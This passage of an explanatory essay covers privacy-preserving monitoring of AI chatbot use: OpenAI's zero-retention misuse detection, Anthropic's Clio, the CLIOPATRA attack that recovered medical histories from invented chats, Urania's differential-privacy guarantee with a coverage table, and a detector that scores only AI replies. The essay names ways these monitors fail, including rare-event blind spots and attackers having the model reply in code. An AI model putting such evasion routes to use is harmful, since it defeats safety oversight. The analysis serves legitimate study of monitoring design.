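OpenAI is trying to keep its promise of zero data retention, which means it doesn't store prompts or responses after processing a request. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previews a system that looks for patterns across related interactions without giving staff access to the content. OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused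 system for detecting AI misuse* reported that in August OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September.

Another approach is to study groups of conversations instead of individual ones. Anthropic's Clio has a language model summarise each conversation without private details, then groups similar summaries and describes each group. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the final descriptions. Clio also exposed misuse that was not visible in single conversations, including a network of accounts that generated search-engine spam without breaking the rules in any one conversation.

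The privacy protections are weaker when Anthropic uses Clio for safety. Anthropic omits the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and can link results to individual accounts, although only a few authorised staff have access. A safety team needs these weaker protections because it has to find and ban the accounts responsible.

Even the full protections can fail. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented chats it targeted. Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, commissioned Imperial College London to audit the privacy of data it shared with outside researchers, and the auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker they studied.

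Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, replace Clio's informal protections with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Let *x* and *x*′ be two collections of conversations that differ by a single conversation, *M* the system that summarises them and *E* any set of possible results. The system must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*,

where *δ* is a small allowance for failure. If *ε* is small, adding or removing one conversation barely changes what the system is likely to publish, so the published summaries reveal little about it. Urania achieves this by adding random noise when it groups conversations, counts them and chooses keywords. The model that writes the summaries receives only the keywords.

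The table shows how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each value of *ε* is the sum of the amounts for each step.

| *ε* | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No guarantee | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The strictest setting lost most of the topics and still gave only a loose privacy guarantee. With *ε* at 5, one conversation could make a particular result up to about 148 times as likely. The guarantee also covers single conversations, so it gives weaker protection to someone who has had many. A bigger problem for safety monitoring is that this method hides whatever is rare. A summary can still show popular uses despite the noise, but it would omit a handful of people planning an attack as well as the patient's diagnosis.

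A monitoring system can also limit which part of a conversation it reads. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes a detector for psychological risks that scores only the AI's replies. The paper recommends testing the detector on synthetic and outside data, so that nobody has to read users' conversations routinely, and warns against using its scores to judge individual users. Scoring only the replies suits a system that looks for bad behaviour by the model. It exposes less of what users write, though a reply often repeats their personal details. It would work poorly against attackers who have the model reply in code.
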